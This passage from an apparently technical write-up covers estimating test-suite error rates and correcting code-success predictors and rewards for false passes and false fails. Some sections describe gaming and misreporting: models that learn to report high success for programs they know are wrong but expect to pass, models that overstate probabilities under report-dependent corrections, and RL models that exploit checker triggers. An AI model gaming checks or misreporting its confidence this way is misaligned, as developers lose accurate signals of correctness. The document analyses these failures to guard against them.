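Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen formula and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test. In the running example, the estimated share of correct programs is (0.65 − 0.20)/0.75 = 60%. If the same suite, with the same error rates, passes 35% of another model's programs, the estimate for that model is 20%, which is two thirds lower even though the pass rate fell by less than half.

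The formula can return impossible values. Suppose all 50 programs in a small batch are incorrect. We would expect about 10 to pass, but if only 7 do, the estimate is −8%. Replacing negative estimates with zero makes the average over many small batches too high. In a large batch, a clearly negative estimate means the assumed a is too high for these programs.

### Reviewing both passes and failures

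The most direct way to learn a and b is to have people judge a random sample of programs. The sample must include both passing and failing programs, but the two groups can be sampled at different rates. Suppose a developer reviews one in ten of the 650 passing programs and one in five of the 350 failing ones, and each sample happens to have the same fraction of correct programs as its group.

| Test result | Reviewed | Found correct | Found incorrect | Programs each one represents | Estimated correct | Estimated incorrect |
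|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 65 | 57 | 8 | 10 | 570 | 80 |
| Fail | 70 | 6 | 64 | 5 | 30 | 320 |

Each reviewed program is weighted by 1 divided by its probability of selection. The weighted counts give a = 80/400 = 20% and b = 30/600 = 5%, which are the true rates. The raw counts give a = 8/72 = 11% and b = 6/63 = 10%, because programs that failed the tests were more likely to be selected for review.

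The same weighting works for finer sampling plans. A developer might review more of the programs where the model's prediction and the test result disagree, since the test result is more likely to be wrong for these. Every program must have a known, non-zero chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for a kind of program that reviewers never see. Reviewing only passing programs is therefore not enough to estimate a or b, since both depend on how many failing programs are correct.

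The main weakness of this method is that reviewers make mistakes. Most failing programs are incorrect, so wrongly accepting even a small share of them has a large effect on b. If reviewers accept 5% of the 320 incorrect failures as correct, they add 16 programs to the 30 genuine false fails, and the estimate of b rises from 5% to 7.5%. Reviewers who know the test result may also be biased towards agreeing with it, so it is better to hide the result from them. Many of the verdicts in Zhang's first two samples of apparent false passes turned out to be wrong on closer inspection, which shows how hard these judgements can be.

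Small samples also leave wide margins of error. With 135 reviews, the 95% range is roughly 11% to 31% for a and 2% to 10% for b.

### Running programs whose status is known

Measuring a and b takes less work on programs already known to be correct or incorrect, such as reference solutions and programs with planted bugs. This assumes that the known programs resemble the model's programs in every way that affects test results.

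Suppose a test suite passes 2% of programs with crude bugs and 50% of programs with subtle ones. If 10% of the known incorrect programs have subtle bugs, the measured false-pass rate is 6.8%. If 40% of the model's incorrect programs have subtle bugs, its actual false-pass rate is 21.2%. With b = 0.05, the measured rate implies that a program that passes with probability 0.65 has a 66% chance of being correct, but the actual rate gives 59%.

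Reference solutions are an especially poor guide to b. Test authors usually check their expected outputs against the reference solution, which ensures that it passes, but a different valid answer may fail. A developer could reweight the known programs to match the model's mix of bugs, but would have to review the model's own programs to learn that mix, which can change during training.

### Reading the rates from near-certain cases

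The line t = a + Jp runs from a, for programs that are certainly incorrect, to 1 − b, for programs that are certainly correct. A developer can therefore estimate a and b without any review by training a predictor on test results, then taking its lowest prediction as a and its highest as 1 − b. This relies on having programs that are almost certainly incorrect and others that are almost certainly correct, which are called anchor points.

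Without anchor points, the method overestimates the error rates. If the programs' chances of being correct range only from 0.1 to 0.9, the lowest and highest pass probabilities in the running example are 0.275 and 0.875, so the method estimates a = 0.275 and b = 0.125. Converting predictions with these rates turns a 0.1 chance of being correct into 0 and a 0.9 chance into 1. In general, the method stretches the range of probabilities to fill the interval from 0 to 1.

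Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, work out the exact conditions for identifying the error rates. The labels must be informative, and the two true classes must be mutually irreducible, meaning that neither is a mixture containing some of the other. For a predictor, this is equivalent to the true probabilities getting arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. They prove that for any noisy data whose two labelled groups differ, exactly one solution satisfies these conditions, and it is the one with the most label noise. Without anchor points, the estimates of a and b are therefore still upper limits.

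They also prove that this is the only solution a general method can choose if it must meet four natural requirements, including that a slight change in the noise never makes the estimated rates jump. This is a reason to prefer the solution when nothing else is known, but it does not show that a particular set of programs contains anchor points.

Another problem with code is that the programs most certain to be incorrect are often the easiest for tests to catch. A program that does not compile is certainly incorrect, but it passes with probability 0, rather than the 0.20 of an ordinary incorrect program. A developer who uses it as an anchor point will conclude that the suite has no false passes. A useful anchor must be certainly incorrect but as likely to pass as an ordinary incorrect program. The upper limits therefore hold only if the error rates are constant.

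The extremes are also hard to estimate, because one strange prediction can set the minimum and memorisation pushes the extremes towards 0 and 1. Blanchard and colleagues train the predictor on one part of the data, make the estimates on another, and use the 1st and 99th percentiles instead of the minimum and maximum.

Their preferred approach is mixture-proportion estimation, which finds the largest share of one population that another could contain. Suppose 100 of the programs in the running example are of a recognisable kind that is always correct. About 95 of them pass and 5 fail, so they make up 14.6% of passes and 1.4% of failures. Dividing the second share by the first gives 0.098, and no other kind of program has a lower ratio. Multiplying this by 350/650, the ratio of failures to passes overall, gives 5/95, so b is 5%. The same method gives the error rate a from a kind of program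 that is always incorrect.

In trials on artificial waveforms and handwritten digits, Blanchard and colleagues mislabelled between 5% and 25% of each observed class. Their mixture estimates came within 3.3 percentage points of the true shares every time. On readings from a detector of neutrons and gamma rays, the true shares were unknown, so they could only check that the estimates made physical sense. All of these shares are measured among cases with a given label, such as the share of passes that are wrong, so they need converting to a and b.

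Reading the extremes directly did worse in these trials, but the comparison was probably unfair because the printed formulas appear to be swapped. In the running example, the formula for the share of failures that are wrong gives 12%, which is the share for passes, and the formula for passes gives 9%, which is the share for failures.

Confident learning estimates the error rates from counts instead of extreme predictions. It treats a program as correct if its predicted chance of passing is at least the average among programs that passed, and as incorrect if its predicted chance of failing is at least the average among programs that failed. It then counts how many programs in each group have the opposite test result. Rank Pruning, an algorithm for learning from noisy labels in Wu (2020), *Intelligence, physics and information*, has its own noise-rate estimators.

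Counting makes the estimates steadier but still requires near-certain cases. Suppose 500 programs have a 90% chance of being correct and 500 have a 30% chance. On the example suite, their chances of passing are 0.875 and 0.425. Confident learning treats the first group as correct and the second as incorrect, so it estimates a = 0.425 and b = 0.125 instead of the true values, 0.20 and 0.05.

### Two suites and two groups of tasks

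A second test suite helps because a developer can measure how often the two suites agree, but two suites alone are not enough to determine the error rates. In an example from Hanada and Futami, half the cases are truly positive, both labels are positive in 31% of cases, both are negative in 31%, and each kind of disagreement occurs in 19%. These frequencies are consistent with error rates of 10% for the first source of labels and 35% for the second, but also with rates of 20% and 30%.

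Hui and Walter solved this problem for diagnostic tests in 1980 by applying two tests to two populations with different disease rates. For code, the populations could be programs for easy tasks and programs for hard tasks. The six unknowns are a and b for each suite and the share of correct programs in each population. There are also six observed frequencies (moments), because each population has a pass rate on the first suite, a pass rate on the second, and a rate of passing both.

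Suppose the first suite has the usual rates of a = 0.20 and b = 0.05, and the second has 0.10 for both. Suppose also that 80% of programs for easy tasks and 30% of those for hard tasks are correct. The developer sees only the first three columns of figures in the table below. The fourth, the product of the first two, is how often programs would pass both suites if the results were independent.

| Tasks | Pass suite 1 | Pass suite 2 | Pass both | Pass both if unrelated |
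|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80.0% | 74.0% | 68.8% | 59.2% |
| Hard | 42.5% | 34.0% | 27.05% | 14.45% |

The groups' pass rates differ by 37.5 points on the first suite and 40 points on the second. Each difference equals the suite's J times the difference between the groups' shares of correct programs, so the second suite's J is 40/37.5 = 1.067 times the first's.

Next comes the excess agreement, which is 0.096 for easy tasks and 0.126 for hard ones. If test errors are independent once correctness is known, this excess comes entirely from the mix of correct and incorrect programs and equals J₁J₂s(1 − s). Dividing it by 1.067 leaves J₁²s(1 − s), which is the same as (r₁ − a₁)(1 − b₁ − r₁), where r₁ is the group's pass rate on the first suite. This gives one equation for each group:

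(0.80 − a₁)(0.20 − b₁) = 0.090

(0.425 − a₁)(0.575 − b₁) = 0.118.

One solution is a₁ = 0.20 and b₁ = 0.05. The other, a₁ = 0.95 and b₁ = 0.80, swaps the meanings of "correct" and "incorrect", and the developer can discard it by assuming that correct programs pass more often than incorrect ones. The Rogan-Gladen formula then gives the shares of programs that are correct, 80% and 30%, which the developer can use to calculate the second suite's error rates.

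The method assumes that each suite has the same error rates on both groups, which is doubtful if hard tasks lead to subtler bugs. The groups must also differ in their share of correct programs, and the estimates become unstable if they differ only slightly. Hanada and Futami measure the stability with the determinant of the six equations' derivatives, J₁²J₂²(s₁ − s₂)², where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' shares of correct programs. If the shares differed by 5 percentage points instead of 50, the determinant would be a hundred times smaller, and small sampling errors could greatly change the estimates.

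They form the groups by splitting cases at a fixed value of the model's prediction. The predictions need not be calibrated, as long as the two groups differ in their true share of correct cases.

With six equations and six unknowns, no equations are left to test the assumptions. A third group adds three frequencies but only one unknown, which leaves two equations to test them.

### Three or more suites

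With three suites, no groups are needed. The seven unknowns are the two error rates for each suite and the share of correct programs. Three suites produce eight patterns of passes and failures, and because the frequencies of these patterns sum to one, seven of them are independent. Dawid and Skene introduced this model in 1979 to estimate the error rates of several observers who judge the same cases.

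Hanada and Futami give an exact solution. Let C₁₂ be the covariance of the first two suites' results, which is the excess agreement from the previous method, and define C₁₃ and C₂₃ in the same way. Let D be the average product of all three suites' deviations from their own pass rates. Then

D²/(C₁₂C₁₃C₂₃) = (1 − 2s)²/(s(1 − s)).

The error rates cancel, so this equation can be solved for s, but s and 1 − s fit equally well. If all three suites pass correct programs more often than incorrect ones, the sign of D determines which is right. A negative D means more than half the programs are correct.

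For example, suppose we add a third suite with a = 0.40 and b = 0.10 to the two above, and 60% of all programs are correct. The covariances are 0.144, 0.090 and 0.096, and D is −0.0144. The left side is 0.167, so s is either 0.40 or 0.60, and it must be 0.60 because D is negative. The first suite's J is the square root of C₁₂C₁₃/(C₂₃s(1 − s)), which is 0.75. Its pass rate is 0.65, so a is 0.65 − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20.

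With real data, the usual approach is to use the expectation-maximisation algorithm to find the rates that make the observed patterns most probable. The algorithm starts from a guess at the rates and uses it to calculate each program's chance of being correct, given its test results. With the true rates, for example, a program that passes the first two suites and fails the third has a 91% chance of being correct, so the algorithm would count it as 0.91 of a correct program and 0.09 of an incorrect one. It then recalculates all the rates from these counts and repeats. Each round makes the observed results at least as probable as before, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is not the best one, so it is sensible to try several starting guesses.

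### When suites share blind spots

Hui and Walter's method and Dawid and Skene's both require the test suites' errors to be independent given a program's true correctness. Test suites can easily break this condition. Two test writers may overlook the same unusual input, and a language model that writes several suites may misread the task in the same way each time. Independence is impossible if one suite contains all the tests of another, because a program that passes the larger suite must also pass the smaller one.

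In the example with two suites, independent errors would let 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of incorrect programs pass both. Suppose a shared blind spot raises this to 8%, while each suite's false-pass rate stays the same. The six equations still have a valid solution, but the estimated false-pass rates are 12.5% and 2% instead of 20% and 10%, and the estimated share of correct programs for hard tasks is 36% instead of 30%. The method attributes all the extra agreement to correctness, so it counts some shared false passes as correct programs. Similarly, suites that share an overly strict reading of the task make the estimate of b too low.

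More suites do not necessarily help. Suppose 40 of the 400 incorrect programs in the running example have a bug that no suite tests for, and otherwise get the same results as correct programs. If the other errors are independent, Dawid and Skene's model fits these results perfectly, but with 640 correct programs instead of 600 and a first-suite false-pass rate of 12% instead of 20%. With four suites, the developer can normally check the model's fit, because there are fifteen free frequencies and only nine unknowns, but this check would not reveal the error.

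Human review can reveal the problem. In the example with two suites, the estimated rates imply that only about 0.5% of the hard-task programs that pass both suites are incorrect. The true figure is 18%, so reviewing 100 of these programs would almost certainly show that the estimate is wrong.

Shared blind spots affect only the estimates of the error rates. Hanada and Futami note that if a developer already knows a and b for each suite, the corrected labels still have the right averages, because each correction depends only on that suite's own error rates. They use these estimators in a method for measuring calibration.

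### How errors in the rates affect the corrected probability

Suppose a predictor reports the true chance of passing, t = a + Jp, but the developer's estimate of a is too high by d. The corrected probability is then

(t − a − d)/(J − d) = p − (1 − p)d/(J − d).

For small d, the shift is about −(1 − p)d/J. If the estimate of b is too high by d instead, the corrected probability is Jp/(J − d), and the shift is about pd/J. The table shows these approximate shifts for an error of 0.04 in the running example, where J is 0.75.

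| True chance of being correct, p | Shift if a is 0.04 too high | Shift if b is 0.04 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.048 | +0.005 |
| 0.5 | −0.027 | +0.027 |
| 0.9 | −0.005 | +0.048 |

An error in the estimate of *a* mainly affects predictions for programs that are probably incorrect, and an error in the estimate of *b* mainly affects predictions for those that are probably correct. A developer who uses the predictions to decide which programs to merge without review should therefore put more effort into measuring *b*. Measuring *a* matters more when the developer is deciding which programs to discard.

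Both shifts grow as J shrinks. On a thin suite with a = 0.80 and b = 0.05, J is 0.15, and the same error of 0.04 in a shifts the probability at p = 0.1 by about 0.24 instead of 0.048. Hanada and Futami show that when both estimates are wrong, the exact shift is the sum of the two effects divided by the estimated J. If both rates are too high by the same amount, the effects cancel at p = 0.5, but they push probabilities below 0.5 towards 0 and those above it towards 1.

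### How many programs to review

The standard error of a measured proportion a is the square root of a(1 − a)/n, where n is the number of independently drawn incorrect programs. With a = 0.20 and n = 400, this is 0.02, so the estimate has a 95% chance of falling within about 0.04 of the true rate. An error of 0.04 can shift the corrected probability by up to 0.048 at p = 0.1, so a program with a 10% chance of being correct could get a corrected probability between about 5% and 15%. Reducing the largest likely shift to 0.01 would take nearly 8,900 incorrect programs.

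Since 40% of the programs in the running example are incorrect, finding 400 incorrect ones takes about 1,000 random reviews. A developer who already has test results for a large pool of programs can review fewer by sampling passes and failures separately. Reviewing 450 passes and 150 failures gives a to within about 4 points and b to within about 2.5. The uncertainty in a comes mostly from the passes, and the uncertainty in b mostly from the failures.

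These figures assume that each program provides independent evidence. Programs written for the same task often share a bug and face the same tests, so their results tend to agree. Suppose the 400 incorrect programs come from 40 tasks with ten programs each, and the correlation between results within a task is 0.5. They then provide only as much information as about 73 independent programs, and the margin of error for a grows from 4 points to 9. Zhang's audit of 2,821 apparent false passes had a margin of error of about 12 points, compared with about 2 if the programs had been independent. When results within a task are this similar, reviewing programs from new tasks reduces the uncertainty far more than reviewing more programs from the same tasks.

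## When errors depend on the task and the program

The corrections so far mostly use a single pair of error rates, but tests miss some bugs much more often than others. In the running example, 80 of the 400 incorrect programs pass. If those 80 all have the repeated-maximum bug and the other 320 have different bugs, the false-pass rate is 100% for programs with the repeated-maximum bug and 0% for the rest. No incorrect program has the 20% rate that the correction assumes. As Zhang points out, errors like these do not average out over training, because a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program on every attempt.

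Error rates can also vary with the difficulty of the task and the skill of the model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers. One checker, which judged answers without a reference solution, rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Its false-pass rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models that wrote the answers got stronger. That checker was not a test suite, but stronger coding models probably also make subtler mistakes, which tests would miss more often.

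### A separate line for every program

Let x stand for everything the predictor can observe about a task and a program, and let a(x) and b(x) be the error rates given that information. The general formula from Menon and colleagues is then

t(x) = a(x) + (1 − a(x) − b(x)) p(x).

Each program now has its own straight line and crossover point. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) gives the same relation for any number of classes and shows that both the overall level of errors and their distribution over the cases matter.

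A developer who knew a(x) and b(x) could still recover p(x), as long as they add up to less than one:

p(x) = (t(x) − a(x)) / (1 − a(x) − b(x)).

Menon and colleagues show that, for any loss, backward correction also works if each program's own error rates replace the averages, but nobody knows these rates.

With constant rates, ranking programs by t also ranks them by p. This is no longer guaranteed, because a program can have a high chance of passing simply because its tests are weak. Menon and colleagues prove that the order survives if a(x) + b(x) is always below one and three further conditions hold:

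- The error rates depend on the program only through a score that puts programs in the same order as p.
- Both rates are highest for programs near p = 0.5 and never rise as p moves away from it.
- The difference b − a never increases as the score rises.

These conditions suit human annotators, who make most of their mistakes on borderline cases, but the second condition is doubtful for tests. A program that looks almost certainly correct can only be wrong in some subtle way, so a probably keeps rising as p approaches 1. If a rises with p and b stays the same or falls, the ranking stays the same, because both changes can only increase t for the better programs.

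The first condition is a bigger problem because it requires programs with the same chance of being correct to have the same error rates. Two programs for different tasks can easily have the same p but very different test suites.

Even when label noise preserves the order of the predicted probabilities, their values can be far off. In one experiment, Menon and colleagues generated 5,000 points whose true class depended only on which side of a line they fell. They flipped labels equally often in both directions, with most of the flips near the line. A predictor trained on these labels closely matched the probabilities of the noisy labels, and a cut-off of one half gave 99.46% accuracy on the true labels. But it gave points near the line a probability of about one half, even though their true class was certain.

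### Two groups of tasks

Suppose the 1,000 programs in the running example come from two groups of tasks, with 300 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each. The first group has thorough tests with a = 0, and the second has thin tests with a = 0.40. Both have b = 0.05. Since the groups contain equally many incorrect programs, the average false-pass rate is still 0.20. For several chances of passing, the table shows the corresponding chance of being correct in each group and the estimate from a correction that uses the average rate.

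| Chance of passing, t | True p, thorough tests | True p, thin tests | Corrected with average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A program with a 40% chance of passing has a 42% chance of being correct in the first group and no chance in the second, but the correction gives 27% for both. The error is largest for programs with a low chance of passing and disappears when that chance is 95%, because every such program is correct, so *a* has no effect.

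Ranking by t can also put programs from different groups in the wrong order, and a single cut-off on t does not suit both groups. A thinly tested program with a 10% chance of being correct passes with probability 0.455, so it ranks above the thoroughly tested one, whose chance is 42%. To accept only programs that are more likely correct than not, a developer needs a cut-off of 0.475 in the first group and 0.675 in the second.

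None of this is visible in the overall total. The first group has 285 passes and the second has 365, for a total of 650, and the average-rate correction puts the overall share of correct programs at exactly 60%. But it puts the share at 49% in the first group and 71% in the second, when the true share in both is 60%. Subtracting the average false-pass rate takes too much from the thoroughly tested programs and too little from the others.

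A predictor whose inputs are unrelated to test quality does not have this problem, so adding inputs can invalidate a correction that used to work.

### A wrong program that will pass

In the hardest case, the model can predict with certainty that its program is wrong (p = 0) and that the suite will pass it (t = 1). The honest report is 0, but both ordinary training and training with the average rates favour a report near 1. The table gives the loss for each report after the program passes, with a = 0.20 and b = 0.05.

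| Loss | Report 0 | Report 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, uncorrected | 1.00 | 0 |
| Brier, backward-corrected | 1.07 | −0.07 |
| Brier, forward-corrected | 0.64 | 0.0025 |
| Log, forward-corrected | 1.61 | 0.05 |

Backward correction makes the problem slightly worse. The honest report's loss is 1.13 higher than the false one's, compared with 1.00 higher without correction, because the corrected label after a pass is 1.067, which is further from the truth than the original label of 1.

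The same problem occurs to a lesser degree when the model can't predict the tests with certainty. Suppose it detects the repeated-maximum bug in the sorting function but estimates a 70% chance that the suite omits that case. Uncorrected training teaches it to report 0.70, and the average-rate correction lowers this only to 0.67. If the estimate is 90%, the correction raises the report from 0.90 to 0.93. The opposite error can occur with correct programs. If the model detects both that its program is correct and that an overly strict test will reject it, it learns to report 0.

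If the suite is certain to pass a program whether or not it is correct, then a(x) = 1 and b(x) = 0, so J is zero for that program. The test result then provides no evidence of correctness, and more accurate estimates of these rates would not help. A score calculated only from test results cannot distinguish an incorrect program of this kind from a correct one that is also certain to pass. Telling them apart requires labels from another source, such as human review or a test that covers the missing case.

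### Whether models can foresee test errors

For this to happen, the model must recognise the bug and predict that the tests will miss it. Strong models can sometimes recognise bugs, as Zhang's trials with language models as judges showed, but probably less often in their own programs, which are the ones whose success they predict.

The second condition can hold without the model seeing the tests. The model could learn from many training results that tests for some kinds of task rarely include empty inputs or repeated values. Differences between tasks are predictable. In Zhang's study, an audit of 16 sample programs per task predicted where false passes would occur in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Training a predictor on test results favors learning such patterns, because they improve its estimate of t.

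No published experiment appears to have settled whether a success predictor for code, trained on results from a weak test suite, predicts passing or correctness when the two differ. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provides suitable data for such an experiment. It includes about 49,000 programming problems with test cases that may not cover everything, and the task is to judge whether a program is correct. A language model wrote some of the programs after being asked for functions that fail some tests but not others, for example by mishandling an edge case.

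An experiment could train one predictor on the results of a weak test suite and another on those of a much stronger one. If the first predictor gave high probabilities to programs that pass the weak suite but fail the strong one, and the second gave them low probabilities, this would suggest that the first had learned to predict the weak suite's mistakes. The researchers would have to check the strong suite's results by hand, since the extra tests can also be wrong.

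*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) provides direct evidence from outside code. It trained strong language models on labels produced by weaker ones. On a task based on preferences between ChatGPT responses, the strong models overfitted to the weak labels when the gap in ability was large. Their accuracy on true labels fell during training, even before they had seen any example twice. Stopping earlier would have given better results, but choosing the stopping point required true labels. The researchers also note that with unlimited data, a model trained simply to fit the weak labels should reproduce them perfectly, including their errors.

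This suggests that a predictor might match the truth for a while if the truth is easier to learn than the labels' mistakes. The benefit would be temporary, and nothing in the loss would preserve it. The result also does not show how quickly a success predictor for code would learn a test suite's errors, which may be easier or harder to learn than a weak model's.

### Random and systematic errors in training

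Models that learn to solve tasks can exploit predictable mistakes in a checker. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors, which are independent of the question and answer once correctness is known, with systematic errors, which depend on them. They trained two language models by reinforcement learning on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They had an exact checker, so they could add specific errors to the reward and still measure true accuracy.

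The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new questions after training.

| Errors added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
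| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors and systematic false fails mainly delay learning, while systematic false passes can halt it early or destroy the ability. The table broadly supports this, although a drop from 93.5% to 80.0% is large for a mere delay. A model can learn to avoid a false fail by changing its format, after which its rewards are accurate. If it can trigger a false pass, it can earn the reward without solving the problem.

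The checker's overall error rate at the start of training poorly predicted how much its errors would harm the model. With the 10% tolerance, the false-pass rate climbed to nearly 1 by about step 50, after which almost every answer earned the reward and the model had little left to learn from. Halving the accepted interval to cover only answers above the true value, or only those below it, reduced the checker's errors at first but led to worse trained models.

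The two keywords had different effects because they encouraged different behaviour. With "Certainly", the models mostly put the word in front of normal reasoning. With "python", they wrote code that they could not run and then gave an arbitrary number as the result. Egashira and colleagues tested this explanation using three-word phrases as triggers. They measured how often each phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it were more or less accurate than other answers to the same question. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers, which were less accurate than average, and training with it as the trigger reduced the true reward to 0.02. Answers containing "Let me verify" were also less accurate than average, but the phrase appeared in only 5.9% of answers. The model stopped using it and reached a true reward of 0.89, about the same as with an exact checker.

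The trigger's reliability also mattered. When the "python" trigger worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but accuracy did not collapse completely, and at 50% the models no longer exploited it. A bug that tests always miss is therefore likely to be more harmful than one they miss half the time, even if both produce the same total number of false passes.

These were arithmetic tasks with artificial errors, and Egashira and colleagues name code generation as one of the areas that still need testing. The models were also learning to answer questions, not to predict success. The results still matter whenever the model that predicts success also writes the programs. If training leads it to write more programs that tests wrongly accept, a false-pass rate measured before training will be too low.

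Using the exact checker in some training steps helped these models, but it would help a predictor much less. Using it in only one of every ten steps mostly removed the early halt in learning, though preventing the "python" collapse required using it in every second step. The false-pass rate usually still rose to 1. By then the faulty checker rewarded every answer equally, so it no longer influenced the model, and the exact checker could guide learning on its own.

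A predictor does not benefit in this way, because a wrong label keeps moving its report in the wrong direction. Suppose a human review supplies the true label for 10% of the programs that the model can identify as wrong but predicts will pass the tests. Under the Brier loss, the best report is the average label, 0.90. Applying average-rate correction to the other 90% raises it to 0.96. Without correction, the developer would have to review 90% of these programs, or give the reviewed ones far more weight, to bring the report down to 0.10.

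### Separate rates for groups of tasks

Developers can address the two-group problem by measuring the rates separately for each group. With a = 0 for the thorough tests and 0.40 for the thin ones, the correction recovers the true 60% in both groups. It also gives the right probability for every program if the rates are constant within each group. Developers could group tasks by difficulty, by the number of tests or by the results of an audit like Zhang's.

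The number of reviews needed grows quickly with the number of groups. Estimating a to within about 4 percentage points took around 1,000 random reviews in the running example, so ten groups would take around 10,000. Smaller groups are more uniform but leave fewer programs for estimating each pair of rates.

Using a separate pair of error rates for each task still ignores differences between bugs. Suppose half of the incorrect programs for the opening task have the repeated-maximum bug, which the six lists always miss, and the other half return the smallest value, which the lists always catch. The task's false-pass rate is then 0.50, but the rate is 1 for the first bug and 0 for the second. A model that can recognise the bugs will still learn to report high probabilities of success for programs with the repeated-maximum bug.

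Learning a(x) and b(x) from the test results themselves requires further assumptions. According to *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021), the error rates are hard to estimate because they depend on the pattern in each case. Existing methods assume, for example, that the rates stay below some limit, that they depend only on parts of the input, or that extra information is available.

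Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, show that without clean labels or strong assumptions, no method can guarantee that its error rate will exceed the best possible rate by less than a constant multiple of the average noise rate. Ordinary training on the noisy labels already achieves the best possible guarantee of this kind. This is a worst-case result about classification, so a method can still do better when its assumptions fit the data.

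### Rates that depend on the report

A developer can also let the error rates vary with the model's report. Suppose a predictor detects bugs that tests tend to miss, and it reports 0 for 100 incorrect programs, 60 of which pass the tests. Its Brier loss on the true labels is zero, but backward correction with the average error rates gives a loss of 0.53, which unfairly penalises the predictor for detecting those bugs. If the developer measures a = 0.60 among programs with a report of 0 and uses that rate for them, the corrected loss is also zero.

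Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, used this method to compare forecasts of extreme heat. They had two datasets on the weather in 2022: ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and the starting data for a high-resolution European forecast. ERA5 contained about 623,000 cases of record-breaking heat and the other dataset about 796,000, but only 317,000 cases appeared in both. If ERA5 is right, the other dataset misses 49% of the record-breaking cases.

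Ferro's error-corrected Brier score assumes that the forecast and the observation are independent once the truth is known. Wessel and colleagues explain that this assumption generally fails when the event is a temperature crossing a threshold. They therefore sorted the forecast probabilities into ten equal ranges and measured a and b in each range, separately for each month, treating each of the two datasets in turn as the truth.

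Without the correction, the AI models and the physics-based forecasts scored about equally well against ERA5 at moderate thresholds, and the physics-based forecasts scored better at the highest. With the correction, the AI models did better whichever dataset counted as the truth.

Wessel and colleagues note that their corrected score is an unbiased estimate of the true Brier score but is no longer proper. Within each range, the corrected labels average out to the true frequency, which makes the estimate unbiased. But the forecaster's report also determines which error rates the score uses, so the score is not proper.

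This can go wrong in training. Suppose a developer has measured a = 0.40 among programs for which the model reports 0.40 and a = 0.05 among those for which it reports 0.60, with b = 0.05 for both. A program from the first group has a 40% chance of being correct, so it passes with probability 0.62. If the model reports 0.40, its expected corrected Brier loss is 0.240. If it reports 0.60, the correction uses the lower false-pass rate, so a pass counts as stronger evidence of correctness and the expected loss falls to 0.233. The model can therefore lower its expected loss by overstating the program's chance of being correct.

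Measuring the rates again would reveal the exaggeration, because programs from the first group would raise the false-pass rate at 0.60. The method is therefore suitable for evaluating a finished predictor, but it is risky as a training loss because the reports change at every step and the measured rates soon become outdated.

The method also needs known outcomes across the whole range of reports. The meteorologists had two complete datasets with hundreds of thousands of extreme events, while a developer may have a few hundred reviewed programs. Even with plenty of data, the correction fails where test results are only weakly related to correctness. Wessel and colleagues consider their estimates unreliable when 1 − a − b falls below 0.05 in any range. If a predictor reports 1 only for programs that are certain to pass the tests, the value at that report is zero.

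### Bounds on the chance of being correct

A developer who cannot measure the rates for each program may still be able to limit them. Suppose a(x) is at most A and b(x) is at most B, with both limits below one. In the formula t = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a, b is at least 0 and a is at most A, so t cannot exceed p + (1 − p)A. Rearranging gives a lower bound on p. Since a is at least 0 and b is at most B, t cannot be less than p(1 − B), which gives an upper bound. Together,

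(t − A)/(1 − A) ≤ p ≤ t/(1 − B),

where a negative lower bound becomes 0 and an upper bound above 1 becomes 1. Without further information, these bounds cannot be any tighter, because some permitted pair of rates produces each end of the range. The table shows them for B = 0.05.

| Chance of passing, t | A = 0.20 | A = 0.40 | A = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.32 | 0 to 0.32 | 0 to 0.32 |
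| 0.40 | 0.25 to 0.42 | 0 to 0.42 | 0 to 0.42 |
| 0.65 | 0.56 to 0.68 | 0.42 to 0.68 | 0 to 0.68 |
| 0.95 | 0.94 to 1 | 0.92 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 |

For the two groups of tasks, A = 0.40 is the right limit. At t = 0.40, the bounds of 0 and 0.42 are exactly the true probabilities in the two groups, so the interval shows uncertainty that is missing from the single figure of 0.27.

Some decisions need only one end of the interval. With A = 0.40 and B = 0.05, a developer who merges programs with at least a 90% chance of being correct can merge those with t of at least 0.94. A developer who discards programs with less than a 30% chance can discard those with t below 0.285. Programs between these thresholds need review or better tests. For predictors that are calibrated to test results, the same bounds apply to each group of programs with the same report. The error rates in each group have to stay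 within the limits only on average.

The method depends on limits that hold, and an average rate from an audit is not a limit because individual problems can exceed it. In the CodeContests audit, the original tests passed about 8% of incorrect submissions on average but 71% on one problem. With A = 0.08, a program with t = 0.95 would seem to have at least a 95% chance of being correct. With A = 0.71, that lower bound falls to 83%.

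The known-wrong program that is sure to pass has a false-pass rate of 1, so no limit below 1 covers it. If a developer has to allow for such programs, even a test-calibrated prediction of 0.99 gives no lower bound above zero on the chance that a program is correct. The upper bound does not depend on the false-pass rate. If tests reject at most 5% of correct programs, a program with a 30% chance of passing has at most a 32% chance of being correct. Low predictions can therefore remain trustworthy when high ones are not, provided that false fails are rare for every kind of program.

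## Corrected scores as rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a single reward can train a model both to write a program and to report the program's chance of success. Test errors then affect both the programs the model writes and how accurately it judges them.

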